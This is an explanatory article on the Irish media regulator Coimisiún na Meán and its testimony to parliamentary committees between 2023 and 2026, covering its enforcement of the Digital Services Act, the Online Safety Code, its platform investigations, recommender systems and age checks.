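# Coimisiún na Meán's testimony to Oireachtas committees on online safety and AI

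## The regulator, its powers and how committees question it

Coimisiún na Meán (Irish for "Media Commission") is Ireland's regulator for broadcasting, video-on-demand services and online safety. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, provided for it in the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, and it opened in March 2023 with the staff and functions of the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland. Its decisions matter well beyond Ireland, because EU law leaves much of the regulation of an online platform to the country where the company has its European headquarters, and many of the largest companies have chosen Ireland. By February 2024 the European Commission had designated 22 services as very large online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. John Evans, the regulator's digital services commissioner, told an Oireachtas committee that 13 of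 the 22 had their EU headquarters in Ireland (*Operation and Resourcing of Coimisiún na Meán*, 2024). These figures may have changed, since the European Commission adds services as they pass the threshold.

Parliament follows the regulator's work mainly through joint committees, which include members of both the Dáil (the lower house) and the Seanad (the upper house). A member of the Dáil is called a TD and is addressed as "Deputy".

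### Commissioners and staff

The regulator began with four commissioners: Jeremy Godfrey as executive chairperson, Niamh Hodnett for online safety, Rónán Ó Domhnaill for media development and Celene Craig for broadcasting, according to Irish Legal News' *Coimisiún na Meán formally established from today*. The government then created a fifth post to implement the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the Business Post's *Ireland's Big Tech-funded media regulator seeks watchdog for online platforms*. Evans took that post. Craig stepped down in March 2024, and Coimisiún na Meán's page *Niamh Hodnett* lists Aoife MacEvilly as broadcasting commissioner.

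Coimisiún na Meán's five commissioners make decisions together, but they oversee different work. Evans, the digital services commissioner, explained in 2024 that he oversees the supervision and investigation of platforms, while the online safety commissioner oversees policy, which means consulting on harms and writing the rules that companies must follow. Questions about what the rules should require therefore belong to the online safety commissioner, and questions about why nobody has fined a company belong to Evans, though both commissioners have answered both kinds in committee.

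In May 2026 the government announced that Hodnett would move to ComReg, the communications regulator, on 22 June (gov.ie, *Minister O'Donovan appoints Niamh Hodnett as a Commissioner to ComReg*). ComReg (2026) confirmed that she started that day. Godfrey took over her duties in the interim, according to the national broadcaster RTÉ. Nearly five months later, on 17 November, Coimisiún na Meán welcomed Sinéad McSweeney as Hodnett's successor but did not give a starting date (*Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner*, 2026). Peter Burke, by then the minister responsible, appointed her after an open competition (Irish Legal News, *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland's Online Safety Commissioner*).

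McSweeney began her public career transcribing Oireachtas debates. She spent eight years in senior roles in the Irish and Northern Irish police and a decade at Twitter, now X, which the regulator is investigating. Under the division of labour Evans described, he rather than McSweeney would handle enforcement against X, but she would still take part in collective decisions.

Recruitment at first fell behind the regulator's forecasts. The regulator began with 40 people and had about 70 in September 2023, when Godfrey hoped to reach 160 by early 2024. In late February 2024, Evans reported 102 staff and moved the expected date for reaching 160 to mid-2024. By May 2026 the regulator had over 300, according to Hodnett in Coimisiún na Meán's *Online Safety Commissioner Niamh Hodnett to join ComReg*.

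### Three sets of rules

Evans described an "online safety framework" in three parts, which he said would end self-regulation in the technology sector.

The Online Safety Code is the national part of the rules. The regulator writes it under the 2022 Act, and it binds video-sharing platforms based in Ireland. It came fully into force in July 2025, as the Irish Examiner noted in *Big social media firms 'don't like being regulated', Oireachtas committee told*. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 10% of relevant turnover, whichever is greater. Hodnett told members in 2023 that the Act also contains criminal sanctions, which can apply to a platform's senior officials in certain circumstances.

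The DSA is an EU regulation, fully applicable since 17 February 2024, that adds duties according to a service's size and type. Every online intermediary needs clear terms and conditions. Online platforms, including social networks, marketplaces and app stores, must also give users a way to flag illegal content and appeal against removals, publish transparency reports, and put enough resources into moderation without relying solely on automated decisions. Very large online platforms must also assess and reduce the risks from their design and use, such as risks to elections or public health. The Act does not cover private messaging. The maximum fine is 6% of turnover.

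The third part, the EU regulation on terrorist content online, requires hosting services to remove terrorist material within an hour of an official order. The regulator became a competent authority under it in November 2023. The regulation has rarely come up in the hearings.

### Who acts against a platform based in Ireland

Under the DSA, a complaint about a post starts with the platform and reaches a public authority late, if at all:

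1. A user tells the platform that a post may be illegal. So can a "trusted flagger", an independent expert body whose reports platforms must handle first.
2. The platform assesses the post. If it removes or demotes it, it must inform the person who posted it and give reasons.
3. A user who disagrees can appeal to the platform, and after that to an out-of-court dispute body where one exists.
4. A user who thinks the platform's procedure itself is failing can complain to the regulator. The regulator examines whether the procedure meets the law. It can demand information, search premises and impose fines.
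5. If the fault lies in how a very large platform manages systemic risk, the case belongs to the European Commission.

Evans had to defend this arrangement almost at once, when Deputy O'Reilly of Sinn Féin raised the case of an Irish podcast, *Free State*, at the Enterprise Committee in February 2024. A platform had taken down a clip about the war in Palestine as disinformation, then restored it after the presenters objected. Evans saw this as the system working as intended. O'Reilly replied that she was concerned about the earlier stage, when people file complaints for political reasons and moderators act on them. Evans placed that problem in step 5, where it is for the European Commission to pick up any moderation bias that curtails free expression, and said that this "takes some time". The answer is correct in law, but it meant that O'Reilly would have to take a complaint about an Irish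 podcast to Brussels.

The witnesses described the division of enforcement between the regulator and the European Commission differently. In September 2023 Godfrey said the regulator would enforce "nearly all" of the DSA's rules for platforms based in Ireland, and that the Commission would also have "a role" in risk assessment and mitigation. Five months later Evans said the Commission had "primary responsibility" for some of the duties that apply only to the largest services. Evans's account is closer to Article 56 of the DSA, which gives the Commission exclusive power over the duties specific to those services. Both authorities can enforce the remaining duties against a very large platform, but the regulator can do so only while the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement.

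As Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, a body each EU member state must appoint, the regulator is the main enforcer of the DSA for smaller platforms based in the country. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission handles some duties of online marketplaces. The regulator both writes and enforces the Online Safety Code, so it does not share enforcement with Brussels as it does under the DSA. One company can therefore face two authorities at once. The regulator investigated X under the DSA, as the Irish Examiner reported in *Media regulator expects to have up to eight probes ongoing*, while the European Commission pursued its own case over X's AI tool, Grok.

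### How a hearing works

Committees invite private companies to hearings, and the companies can decline. This is typical of Europe, as Baker (2026) noted in *Are social media firms fronting up to public scrutiny?*. In August 2026 TikTok refused to appear in public before the media committee to discuss videos of dangerous driving and offered a private briefing instead. It objected to being the only video-sharing company called, according to Sherlock in *TikTok declines to attend public hearing of Media committee*. In September, after talks with the police and the regulator, it agreed to appear, as The Irish Times reported in *TikTok agrees to appear before Oireachtas media committee after initial refusal* (2026).

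The witness submits an opening statement, which the committee publishes, and reads it aloud. At the September 2023 hearing, statements were limited to five minutes. Members then took turns in nine-minute slots that covered both questions and answers. These limits affect how much witnesses can explain. Deputy Munster, the first questioner that day, cut off an explanation of how the regulator would supervise platforms just as Godfrey was handing over to Evans, because she had other questions to ask.

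Witnesses who speak from within the parliamentary precincts have absolute privilege, so nobody can sue them for defamation over their evidence. The chair also reminds them of a long-standing practice that they should not criticise or accuse an identifiable person or organisation, even without giving a name. If a remark may be defamatory, the chair will direct the witness to stop. Because the practice covers companies, it is awkward to apply in hearings about a handful of very well-known ones. When the chair asked specifically about dealings with TikTok in 2023, Hodnett said she "would not want to dwell on any one in particular". She did not cite the practice, and a regulator has other reasons not to discuss a company it may later have to sanction.

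A committee can make recommendations but cannot direct the regulator. It usually publishes a report, such as the media committee's November 2024 report on disinformation and media literacy (Oireachtas). That committee's successor published another in May 2026, calling for measures including safer recommender systems and tougher enforcement, according to MLex's *Irish parliamentary committee urges stronger online safety rules* (2026). Its chair, Alan Kelly, could only say he hoped the government would accept the recommendations, as Clarke reported in *Social media recommendations should be accepted across government, minister says*. The committee has more influence over the law and public spending. According to the Oireachtas' page *Committee on Arts, Media, Communications, Culture and Sport* (2026), its remit covers legislation, policy and spending across the department and the bodies attached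 to it.

### The first hearing, September 2023

All five commissioners presented their first work programme to the media committee on 27 September 2023 (Oireachtas, *Engagement with Coimisiún na Meán on the 2023 Work Programme*, 2023). Much of the session was about broadcasting, especially the loss of public trust in RTÉ that year. The commissioners also made several promises on online safety and gave dates for them.

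Godfrey said the Online Safety Code and the regulator's role as Digital Services Coordinator would both be in place early in 2024. The coordinator role was in place on time. Ireland was one of six member states with a coordinator ready when the DSA fully applied, and the contact centre that Godfrey had promised for worried users opened two days later. The code was still a draft at the end of February 2024 and did not fully apply until July 2025.

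That delay affects another promise, the 2022 Act's mechanism for individuals to complain about particular pieces of content. Godfrey said the regulator would follow an expert group's advice and run the code for a year before designing the mechanism. In the meantime, nominated organisations would be able to act as "super complainants", and the regulator would still have a limited ability to step in where someone faced urgent and severe harm. The year ended in July 2026 if counted from when the code fully applied.

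Members mostly wanted to know what the regulator could force companies to do. Munster asked how it would stop algorithms from creating echo chambers. Hodnett cited the coming code and the DSA's requirement that very large platforms offer an alternative recommender system (the software that selects and ranks what a user sees). Munster replied that it was "not very clear how Coimisiún na Meán can stop this".

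A senator asked what would happen if X ignored the regulator. He said the committee had tried to get X's views without success and understood that the company no longer had a public affairs team in Ireland. Hodnett answered that the regulator had "good engagement" with that team. Nobody at the hearing reconciled the two accounts. Godfrey said companies ranged from those that try to comply to those with no interest in doing so. He said the regulator would get the last group's attention "one way or another" and would move much faster to formal enforcement against them.

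Senator Carrigy made the most specific demand, calling for a minimum age of at least 15 for social media accounts, without waiting for EU legislation, and for compulsory online safety lessons in every school, paid for by the platforms. Hodnett committed only to consulting on age verification, but said that asking children to declare their own age does not work.

AI came up in the closing minutes. Godfrey spoke of the recommender systems that platforms run and said the EU's AI Act would "probably not be for us". When another member pressed him on generative AI, he conceded that he had given "a slightly misleading impression", since users' deepfakes would matter to the regulator too. Hodnett said the regulator was not using AI in its own work at the time. Contrary to Godfrey's forecast, by February 2026 she was telling the committee that her office would take on duties under the AI Act, according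 to RTÉ (2026).

### The hearings, 2023 to 2026

Other committees soon invited the regulator too. The EU Affairs Committee questioned Godfrey and two of his directors before the 2024 European elections, as the Oireachtas' *European Elections 2024, Voting Rights and Combating Disinformation* (2024) records. That June, the media committee invited the regulator's representatives, among other witnesses, to a session on disinformation, according to EDMO (2024), a European network that studies the subject. A committee on artificial intelligence heard Godfrey on 24 February 2026, the day before Hodnett appeared at the media committee. RTÉ's *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes* and the Law Society's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026) covered his evidence.

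In September 2026 the media committee discussed dangerous driving videos, with the regulator due to speak alongside three platforms (The Irish Times, *Children need stronger protection from harmful online crime content, media watchdog says*, 2026). TDs there raised the idea of making company directors criminally liable (The Irish Times, *Prospect of social media company directors being held criminally liable*, 2026). Three years earlier, Hodnett had told the committee's predecessor that the 2022 Act already allows something close to this.

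| Date | Joint committee | Witnesses for the regulator | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Tourism, Culture, Arts, Sport and Media | Godfrey, Craig, Evans, Hodnett, Ó Domhnaill | First work programme | Oireachtas |
| 28 February 2024 | Enterprise, Trade and Employment | Evans, Tiernan Kenny | Operation and resourcing; the DSA | Oireachtas |
| 20 March 2024 | European Union Affairs | Godfrey, Anne Marie Pollock, Stephanie Comey | European elections and disinformation | Oireachtas |
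| 26 June 2024 | Tourism, Culture, Arts, Sport and Media | Representatives invited | Disinformation and media literacy | EDMO |
| Second half of 2025 | European Union Affairs | Evans | Platforms' resistance to regulation | Irish Examiner |
| Late 2025 | Arts, Media, Communications, Culture and Sport | Evans | Investigations under way and expected | Irish Examiner |
| 24 February 2026 | Artificial Intelligence | Godfrey | AI-generated sexual imagery; the AI Act | RTÉ |
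| 25 February 2026 | Arts, Media, Communications, Culture and Sport | Hodnett | Grok; the DSA and AI Act | RTÉ |
| 23 September 2026 | Arts, Media, Communications, Culture and Sport | Representatives due to attend | Dangerous driving videos | The Irish Times |

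## Enforcement against platforms

On 28 February 2024, eleven days after the DSA began to apply in full, Evans told the Enterprise Committee how he planned to enforce it. He had no cases to report yet, and his division was still building its teams. He told members that the aim was "to change behaviours at the platforms" rather than to collect fines.

### Supervision by risk

The regulator cannot supervise every service equally closely. According to the Oireachtas transcript, Evans estimated that Ireland had at least 400 providers besides the 13 very large services with EU headquarters there, ranging from tiny ones to some nearly large enough to join that group. He sorted services by how much harm he judged each could cause and supervised the riskiest most closely. Three teams shared the 13 largest services, a fourth covered the smaller ones, a fifth handled regulatory operations and a sixth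 handled major investigations.

The supervisors were to deal with companies directly, read their risk assessments and compare them with what users told the contact centre. That would show the regulator where to enforce first. Deputy Stanton asked whether the regulator would simply wait for complaints. Evans said it could open investigations on its own initiative, but could not become a "general monitor of the Internet".

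The contact centre provided little evidence at first. Tiernan Kenny, the regulator's director of communications, said it had received 108 contacts in the nine days since it opened. Some were about broadcasting, and some came from people who wanted the regulator to remove a post they disliked. Staff had passed seven to the complaints team as possible breaches of the DSA.

Another member asked whether the regulator could penalise a messaging platform that people had used to help coordinate the Dublin riots of November 2023. Evans said the regulator had no DSA powers at the time but had called platforms in, and they came the next day, with the European Commission also present. He said it could now act if a platform had broken the rules in handling a user's report. If the platform's general safeguards were too weak, that would be a systemic case, which he said was "not an overnight fix". He accepted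 that "people need to see the teeth being used" if the public is to have confidence in the system.

### Complaints, bias and freedom of expression

The complaint procedure leaves most decisions to the platforms, and users have six months to appeal to them. Kenny said the regulator might have to decide whether a post was illegal, but only at the very end of the process. A member pointed out that the post could stay online until then. Kenny replied that the regulator expected platforms to get the vast majority of decisions right and to correct most of their mistakes on appeal. The regulator's complaints team had only seven cases, which was little evidence of whether platforms were meeting that expectation.

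Members repeatedly raised the delay. In the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán is investigating social media firms*, an interview from December 2025, Evans acknowledged that abuse might already have done its damage by the time a complaint reached the regulator. Politicians described such abuse to him whenever he appeared before a committee. Around 20% of a sample of election candidates the regulator spoke to had received threats to kill or harm them or their families. Evans said there was "a degree of confusion" about the regulator's role, because it examines whether a platform's reporting system works and does not rule on individual posts.

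In February 2024, O'Reilly raised the opposite worry, that platforms would remove lawful posts too readily. The *Free State* presenters had got their clip back, but she noted that one of them was a barrister, well able to fight his case. She also raised the problem of politically motivated complaints and asked whether the pressure to act quickly would push companies towards "imperfect or opaque algorithmic tools".

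Evans replied that the regulator would check whether the reporting procedure worked, as Article 16 of the DSA requires, and that the European Commission could act if a company spent too little on moderation. O'Reilly then raised the outsourcing of moderation, often to low-paid workers two contracts removed from the platform. Evans had no view on outsourcing itself, but said the platform would have to deal with any systematic bias or poor decisions it produced.

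These answers cover a platform whose whole system is biased, but they offer much less to someone who loses a single post to a politically motivated complaint. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. But a politically motivated complaint can still look plausible, and a person who files only one would not trigger the rule.

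In its opening statement, the regulator said it was not its job to be an online censor or to tell people what they can or cannot say. A member asked how that fitted with the law on threats of violence, and Evans agreed the statement needed qualifying. Under the DSA, content is illegal if EU or national law makes it so, so the same post can be illegal in one member state and legal in another. Kenny said people had accused the regulator of having the power to order removals arbitrarily, and he wanted to "hammer home" that it regulates systems.

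Disinformation is harder to fit into this account because much of it is legal. At the EU Affairs Committee in autumn 2025, independent senator Rónán Mullen asked Evans whether the regulator had a role in policing "mal-information", in an exchange that the conservative news site Gript quoted at length. The Department of Communications defines the term as information that is based on reality but used to harm or threaten a person, an organisation or a country. Evans had not heard the term, so Mullen gave the example of accurate crime statistics about a particular group, which might cause hostility. Evans said he thought mal-information was "still a kind of mis- or disinformation" and could count as a systemic risk under the DSA. He added that such judgements get harder the further content is from being illegal.

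Mullen concluded in a social media post that accurate information "may still fall foul of the regulator". This is overstated, because the duty to reduce systemic risks applies to very large platforms rather than their users, and the European Commission enforces it, not the Irish regulator. Still, Evans's answer gave him some reason for concern. The DSA's risk categories include harm to public debate and elections, and they do not depend on whether a statement is true. A platform could therefore show an accurate post to fewer people to reduce a risk. It would also have to weigh the risk to freedom of expression, another of the DSA's categories, but the platform would make the initial judgment.

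### From reviews to formal investigations

In September 2024 the regulator took its first formal step on reporting systems, reviewing whether platforms made it easy enough to report illegal content. The Law Society's *CnaM reviews platforms' reporting mechanisms* (2024) traced the regulator's concern to an initial review, information from the contact centre and complaints passed on by other European regulators. These were roughly the sources Evans had said he would use. He did not open a formal investigation for another 14 months.

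Evans told the EU Affairs Committee that the regulator faced "resistance" from large firms that "don't like being regulated", the Irish Examiner reported. The regulator was already examining whether companies such as X and Meta complied with the Online Safety Code. In the December interview, he attributed the resistance largely to the cost of changing services to comply with the law.

The first formal investigation under the DSA, in November 2025, was into X. The regulator's supervision team already had concerns about how the company handled complaints, and it received further information from a user and from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Dublin People's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigation into Twitter* (2025) listed what the regulator would examine:

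- whether people can appeal when they report a post for breaking X's terms of service and X decides to leave it up
- whether X tells them the outcome of their report and informs them of their right to appeal
- whether its internal complaints system is easy to find and use.

This falls under Article 20 of the DSA, which gives users the right to an effective internal appeal. Evans called that right a "cornerstone" of the DSA. His answer to O'Reilly also depended on it, since the *Free State* presenters recovered their clip by appealing. If X's users cannot appeal properly, the procedure he described to her fails well before the regulator becomes involved.

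The investigation can end in a fine, which a court must confirm, or in a binding agreement by X to fix the problem.

Later that November, Evans told the media committee that the regulator had reached a "level of maturity" and expected to have up to eight investigations under way within a year, according to the Irish Examiner. Members had been complaining about children's access to pornography, misinformation and personal abuse. Fine Gael deputy Keira Keogh said that children had been able to watch the murder of Charlie Kirk, an American right-wing influencer, within minutes of it happening. Evans replied that the regulator and its laws were new, and that until then it had been monitoring platforms and requesting information from them. He also warned that acting against only a few companies would drive users to others, so he wanted European regulators to move together. As an example of what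 to expect, he cited Pornhub, which had blocked its site in France during a dispute with regulators there.

The number of cases grew quickly at first. By December the regulator was also investigating TikTok and LinkedIn under the DSA. In August 2026 Godfrey said that five investigations were under way, according to Irish Legal News' *Coimisiún na Meán asks TikTok to account for harmful content*. The later cases include investigations into Meta's recommender systems. Evans had forecast "up to" eight, and the year the forecast covered had three months left. The regulator could still reach eight, but only if it opened three more cases by November without closing any.

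Godfrey said the regulator had not yet used its power to impose fines. In the December interview Evans had refused to give a timetable: "It takes as long as it takes to get it right." His investigators would probably need several rounds of evidence and perhaps interviews, and their work had to withstand a court challenge. The European Commission's record suggests that such investigations are slow even for a larger authority. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, it fined the company €120 million over blue checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. At the same pace, the Irish case against X would finish in late 2027.

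A court challenge is a real possibility. By December 2025 the regulator had successfully defended judicial reviews, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and X had recently filed two more.

Evans argued that fines were not the only measure of success. X had introduced age checks without enforcement action, though the regulator still had to assess whether they worked. TikTok had delayed the European launch of TikTok Lite, an app with features that regulators feared could be addictive, after the Irish regulator and some European counterparts intervened. These changes may well have protected more people than a fine would have. Evans admitted that such changes are hard for the public to see, and a committee would also find them difficult to check.

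### The M9 crash and the September 2026 hearing

In the early hours of Sunday 16 August 2026, five teenagers died when their car, travelling the wrong way on the M9 motorway in County Kildare, hit another car head-on. Three sisters and their seven-year-old nephew in the other car were seriously injured. Justin Kelly, the head of the Irish police, later suggested that some people drove recklessly for "social media likes". He was describing a pattern in some cases, and his remark did not establish why this crash happened.

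Godfrey asked TikTok for a "full account" of the harmful content it had seen and what it had done about it. Once the company replied, the regulator would assess whether it had broken the rules and could then open an investigation. He said the regulator's main job was to make sure platforms had systems for taking such material down proactively. TikTok said it was "closely monitoring" content related to the crash and would remove videos and accounts that broke its rules.

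Alan Kelly, the media committee's chair, invited TikTok to a hearing on 23 September. He wanted to learn how the company finds and removes videos glorifying illegal activity, according to The Labour Party's *TikTok must explain how it tackles content glorifying illegal activity* (2026). TikTok declined. According to Sherlock, it objected to being the only video-sharing company on the list and said it could not appear while the police and the regulator were looking into the matter. Kelly called the refusal "a slap in the face to the Irish Public" in The Labour Party's *TikTok refusal to attend Oireachtas Committee a slap in the face* (2026). He invited the company again the next day, according to The Irish Times' *Alan Kelly urges TikTok to reconsider ‘refusal to engage’ with Oireachtas committee* (2026).

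TikTok declined the first two invitations before agreeing to attend. It had objected to appearing alone, but Meta and Google also came. Loughlin (2026) writes in *Social media giants are too comfortable playing by their own rules* that some companies still "flatly refused" to appear.

Platforms had avoided the committees before. TikTok, Facebook and Instagram declined an invitation in April 2023, as Baker noted, and X refused to discuss Grok in early 2026. Meta, Google and TikTok attended a hearing that February, but only on condition that three of the four invited companies appeared. Kelly told them this was "unacceptable", according to The Irish Times' *Social media groups cannot catch all harmful posts, TikTok tells Oireachtas committee* (2026).

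TikTok's position for the September hearing was that responsibility for criminal acts "rests with the individual" (Loughlin, 2026, *Tiktok to tell politicians that responsibility for criminal acts*). The committee, however, had asked how the company handles videos of dangerous driving, and TikTok's evidence on that was incomplete. It told members how many such videos it had identified since the crash, a figure that Midlands 103's *TikTok Response To Dangerous Driving Content Questioned By TDs* printed as "1,6000", which could mean 1,600 or 16,000. It did not tell them how many people had watched the viral motorway videos, so members could not judge whether TikTok had removed them before or after they spread. Kelly called the company's response on taking down harmful content "questionable".

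The regulator, unlike the committee, can demand such figures, so Godfrey's request for a full account may produce more information than the hearing did.

The regulator told the committee that it was concerned about the "glorification of dangerous activity" (The Irish Times, *Google, Meta and TikTok to defend record of policing illegal content*, 2026) and that children needed stronger protection from harmful crime content. Loughlin's *Regulator pushes for online platforms to be 'removed from market'* (2026) reports that it also wanted platforms that fail to protect children "removed from market", although it had not yet fined anyone under the DSA. Removal would go well beyond the DSA's existing power to restrict access to a service. Under Article 51, a national coordinator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily, as a last resort, and only if the platform's breach involves a criminal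 offence that threatens someone's life or safety. A general failure to protect children would not meet that test.

### Personal liability for directors

Some members would rather penalise the people who run the companies. Deputy Malcolm Byrne of Fianna Fáil raised the idea at the media committee on 25 February 2026, after Spain announced laws that would make technology executives liable for harmful content. Hodnett said the regulator was following the Spanish work "with interest". She said Spain was considering criminal sanctions for promoting illegal content through recommender systems, and whether directors should also be liable. She did not say whether Ireland should do the same.

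Seamus Hempenstall, a principal officer at the Department of Communications, said that pursuing individuals was "very complex" but "isn't off the table", as quoted in RTÉ's *Department not ruling out holding social media bosses liable*. For the moment, the Department's priority was to help the regulator apply existing laws.

Deputy Joanna Byrne of Sinn Féin asked why X had not already been fined under Irish law, and said that leaving the Grok case to the EU allowed the regulator and the Department to "sit back on your hands". The division of powers under the DSA answers part of her criticism, since the European Commission already had a case open. It does not explain the lack of fines under the Online Safety Code, which the regulator enforces alone. However, the code had been fully in force for only seven months, and Evans had already said that investigations would take a long time.

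TDs raised criminal liability again at the September hearing, where Kelly questioned whether new legislation or regulations were needed, according to The Irish Times. The criminal sanctions that Hodnett mentioned in 2023 are in the 2022 Act, the basis for the Online Safety Code. The five investigations that Godfrey counted in August could lead to fines on companies under the DSA. To make directors personally liable for the same failures, the Oireachtas would probably have to pass a new law. If it followed Spain in focusing on recommender systems, it would also have to avoid conflict with the Commission's exclusive power over the largest platforms' systemic risks.

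## Children's safety and recommender systems

The regulator first appeared before the Children's Committee on 20 February 2024, when the committee was examining how artificial intelligence affects children. The Online Safety Code was still a draft, and public consultation on it had closed three weeks earlier. Hodnett gave the opening statement, accompanied by Karen McAuley, the regulator's director of policy for children and vulnerable adults, and Declan McLoughlin, its director of codes and rules.

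According to the Oireachtas transcript, Hodnett told members that recommender systems could amplify harmful content, show children material unsuitable for their age, and keep people online for too long. She also mentioned disinformation and the risk that these systems would help adults form inappropriate relationships with children. AI could also help protect children, for example by estimating a user's age or reducing how much harmful content human moderators have to see.

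The draft code would require video-sharing platforms to check ages effectively, offer parental controls and handle complaints promptly. Hodnett repeated that asking users to declare their own age was not enough. She did not want to prescribe a technique, because technology changes.

In draft guidance, Coimisiún na Meán suggested three ways to check users' ages: an identity document with a live selfie, a selfie with biometric age estimation, or a declared age backed by an estimate based on how the person uses the service. Its *Consultation Document* (2023) also proposed that platforms disclose their targets for how many children of different ages they would wrongly class as adults. For parental controls, it suggested that children's accounts start with privacy settings on and location sharing off.

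Hodnett also told the committee about "supplementary measures" on recommender systems. These became the most disputed part of the draft.

### The dispute over profiling

A week earlier, Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had asked the same committee to press the regulator for a binding rule requiring platforms to keep recommendations based on profiling off until a user switched them on. Platforms profile users by collecting data on their behaviour and interests, and use the profiles to choose what to show them.

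*Tech companies will not save our kids* (Ryan, 2024) cited an Amnesty International test in which researchers opened a TikTok account as a 13-year-old girl interested in mental health. Within about an hour, TikTok was recommending videos that glamorised suicide. The test showed that TikTok could recommend such videos to a vulnerable child, but it did not measure how often this happened to real children.

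Ryan also cited a poll in which 82% of respondents supported such a rule. But the question asked whether companies should have to stop collecting data on matters such as people's sexual desires, political views and health, and using it to choose videos, unless people had asked them to. Some respondents may have objected mainly to the data collection, so the poll is weaker evidence for the rule than Ryan suggested.

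He told members that the coming code was "anticipated to introduce" the rule, though perhaps not in a strictly binding form. The regulator had proposed much less. It had listed its recommender measures in an appendix of possible later additions and said it did not intend to include them in the first code. Platforms would have had to consider eight measures, including turning profiling off by default, and explain whether and how they had adopted each one, so they could have left profiling on if they gave a reason.

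The same appendix contained a stricter duty, which would have applied whatever explanation a platform gave. Platforms would have had to ensure that their recommender systems did not expose anyone to content that "in aggregate, causes harm". This would have covered, for example, a long run of beauty videos that could contribute to an eating disorder even if no single video broke a rule.

In her opening statement, Hodnett described recommender safety as a measure "we have proposed in our draft online safety code", but did not say that the regulator was keeping it for a possible later version. A member who had heard Ryan the week before could reasonably have concluded that the first code would include it.

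### What the code left out

On 27 May 2024 Coimisiún na Meán published a revised draft with no rules on recommender systems. Its *Response to Consultation* (2024) explained that it had also decided not to pursue a supplementary code "at this time". Ryan called this "a dangerous U-turn", The Irish Times reported in *Regulator targets harmful video-sharing content with updated code* (2024). ICCL (2024) said an earlier draft had included "requirements" for companies to turn off profiling-based systems. The regulator replied that any such proposal was "not intended to be in the first Code", RTÉ reported.

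The regulator was right about the first code, and ICCL had overstated the earlier proposal. But in December the regulator had considered it appropriate to require recommender safety plans in a later code, and by May it had dropped the idea.

It gave the DSA as its reason, and Hodnett made the same argument on RTÉ radio. It did not dispute the harm. It said recommender systems were likely to be unsafe for minors unless designed to avoid four risks:

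- feeds that are harmful in aggregate, including "rabbit holes"
- encouraging minors to spend a harmful amount of time on the service
- amplifying harmful or age-inappropriate content
- profiling minors without giving them child-centred ways to control it.

The regulator had therefore described what a safe feed for children would look like, but chose not to make that description binding.

Technology companies had opposed any recommender rules in the code. TikTok argued that the proposed guidance went "significantly further" than the DSA and conflicted with it, according to RTÉ. The regulator accepted that the DSA is a "maximum harmonisation" law, which generally stops member states from adding their own requirements on matters it covers. However, the DSA does not override the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU law the code is based on. The regulator said the DSA was the more appropriate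 route for recommender rules, but did not say that EU law prevented it from making its own.

The Children's Committee published its own report, *Safeguarding children in the age of AI*, on 9 October 2024, according to the Oireachtas. The regulator adopted its Online Safety Code the next day (Lacourt, *Irish regulator adopts Online Safety Code*, 2024), so the report came too late to influence it. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted in *A new digital era* (2024) that the adopted code does not deal directly with recommender systems.

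The DSA gives users more information and choice, but it does not require platforms to turn profiling off by default. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. If they offer more than one type of feed, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 28 requires platforms open to children to protect children's privacy, safety and security. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems and offer at least one feed that does not use profiling.

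The DSA is weaker on smaller platforms because its risk-assessment duties do not apply to them, so the regulator must rely mainly on the general duty in Article 28. In the 2023 consultation document, the regulator noted concerns about smaller services recommending information on suicide methods, especially to children. In May 2024 it promised to use its own powers to check whether recommender systems comply with Article 28, to support the European Commission's investigations and to help write EU guidelines.

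### The Meta investigations

The regulator opened its first formal cases on recommender systems two years later, on 5 May 2026, one into Facebook and one into Instagram, both owned by Meta. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), investigators will examine whether users can easily choose and keep a feed that does not use profiling. They will also examine whether the apps use "dark patterns", designs that deceive or manipulate people, to steer users away from that feed. Article 25 of the DSA prohibits such designs.

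Part of the evidence came from a complaint that the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom, EDRi and GFF, with Convocation Research + Design, made in April 2025 on behalf of an Irish user of both apps. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) points out that the regulator took over a year to open a case. The regulator said it had also relied on reviews by its own supervision team. Meta rejected any suggestion that it had breached the DSA, according to Brandstätter's *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design* (2026).

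Evans linked the investigations to public concern about algorithms that repeatedly push harmful content to children. However, they are about whether people can choose a feed that is not based on profiling, and the regulator did not open them under Article 28. If it finds against Meta, the company may have to make that feed easier to find and keep, but a teenager who does not look for it could still get the profiled one.

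The DSA's division of powers probably explains this choice, because the European Commission had been investigating since May 2024 whether Facebook and Instagram protect minors, including from "rabbit-hole" effects. In May 2026, Evans said the regulator was involved in four of the Commission's investigations, without naming the companies.

The two Meta cases and the three opened in late 2025 account for the five investigations Godfrey counted in August, so both Meta cases were apparently still open then.

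### Age checks

The final code has stricter rules on pornography and violence than on who can open an account. Platforms that allow pornography or "gross or gratuitous violence" must use age assurance so that children cannot normally see this content. Age assurance can be any method of establishing age, from estimation to document checks, except self-declaration alone. Platforms that admit children aged 15 or under must also offer parental controls.

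The draft went further and would have required platforms to use age checks to keep underage children off their services altogether. Coimisiún na Meán removed that obligation in May 2024, though it agreed that underage accounts could lead to harm. It said that checking age whenever someone opened an account might interfere with the privacy and free expression of adults and older children, and it expected platforms to reduce the harm in other ways. The code therefore did not include the minimum age of at least 15 that Senator Carrigy had called for in 2023.

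Evans told the media committee in November 2025 that X must have effective age checks because it permits pornography. X had introduced checks by December, but the regulator had not yet assessed them. This part of the code is easier to enforce than a general duty to keep children safe, because an investigator can test whether a child's account can reach adult videos.

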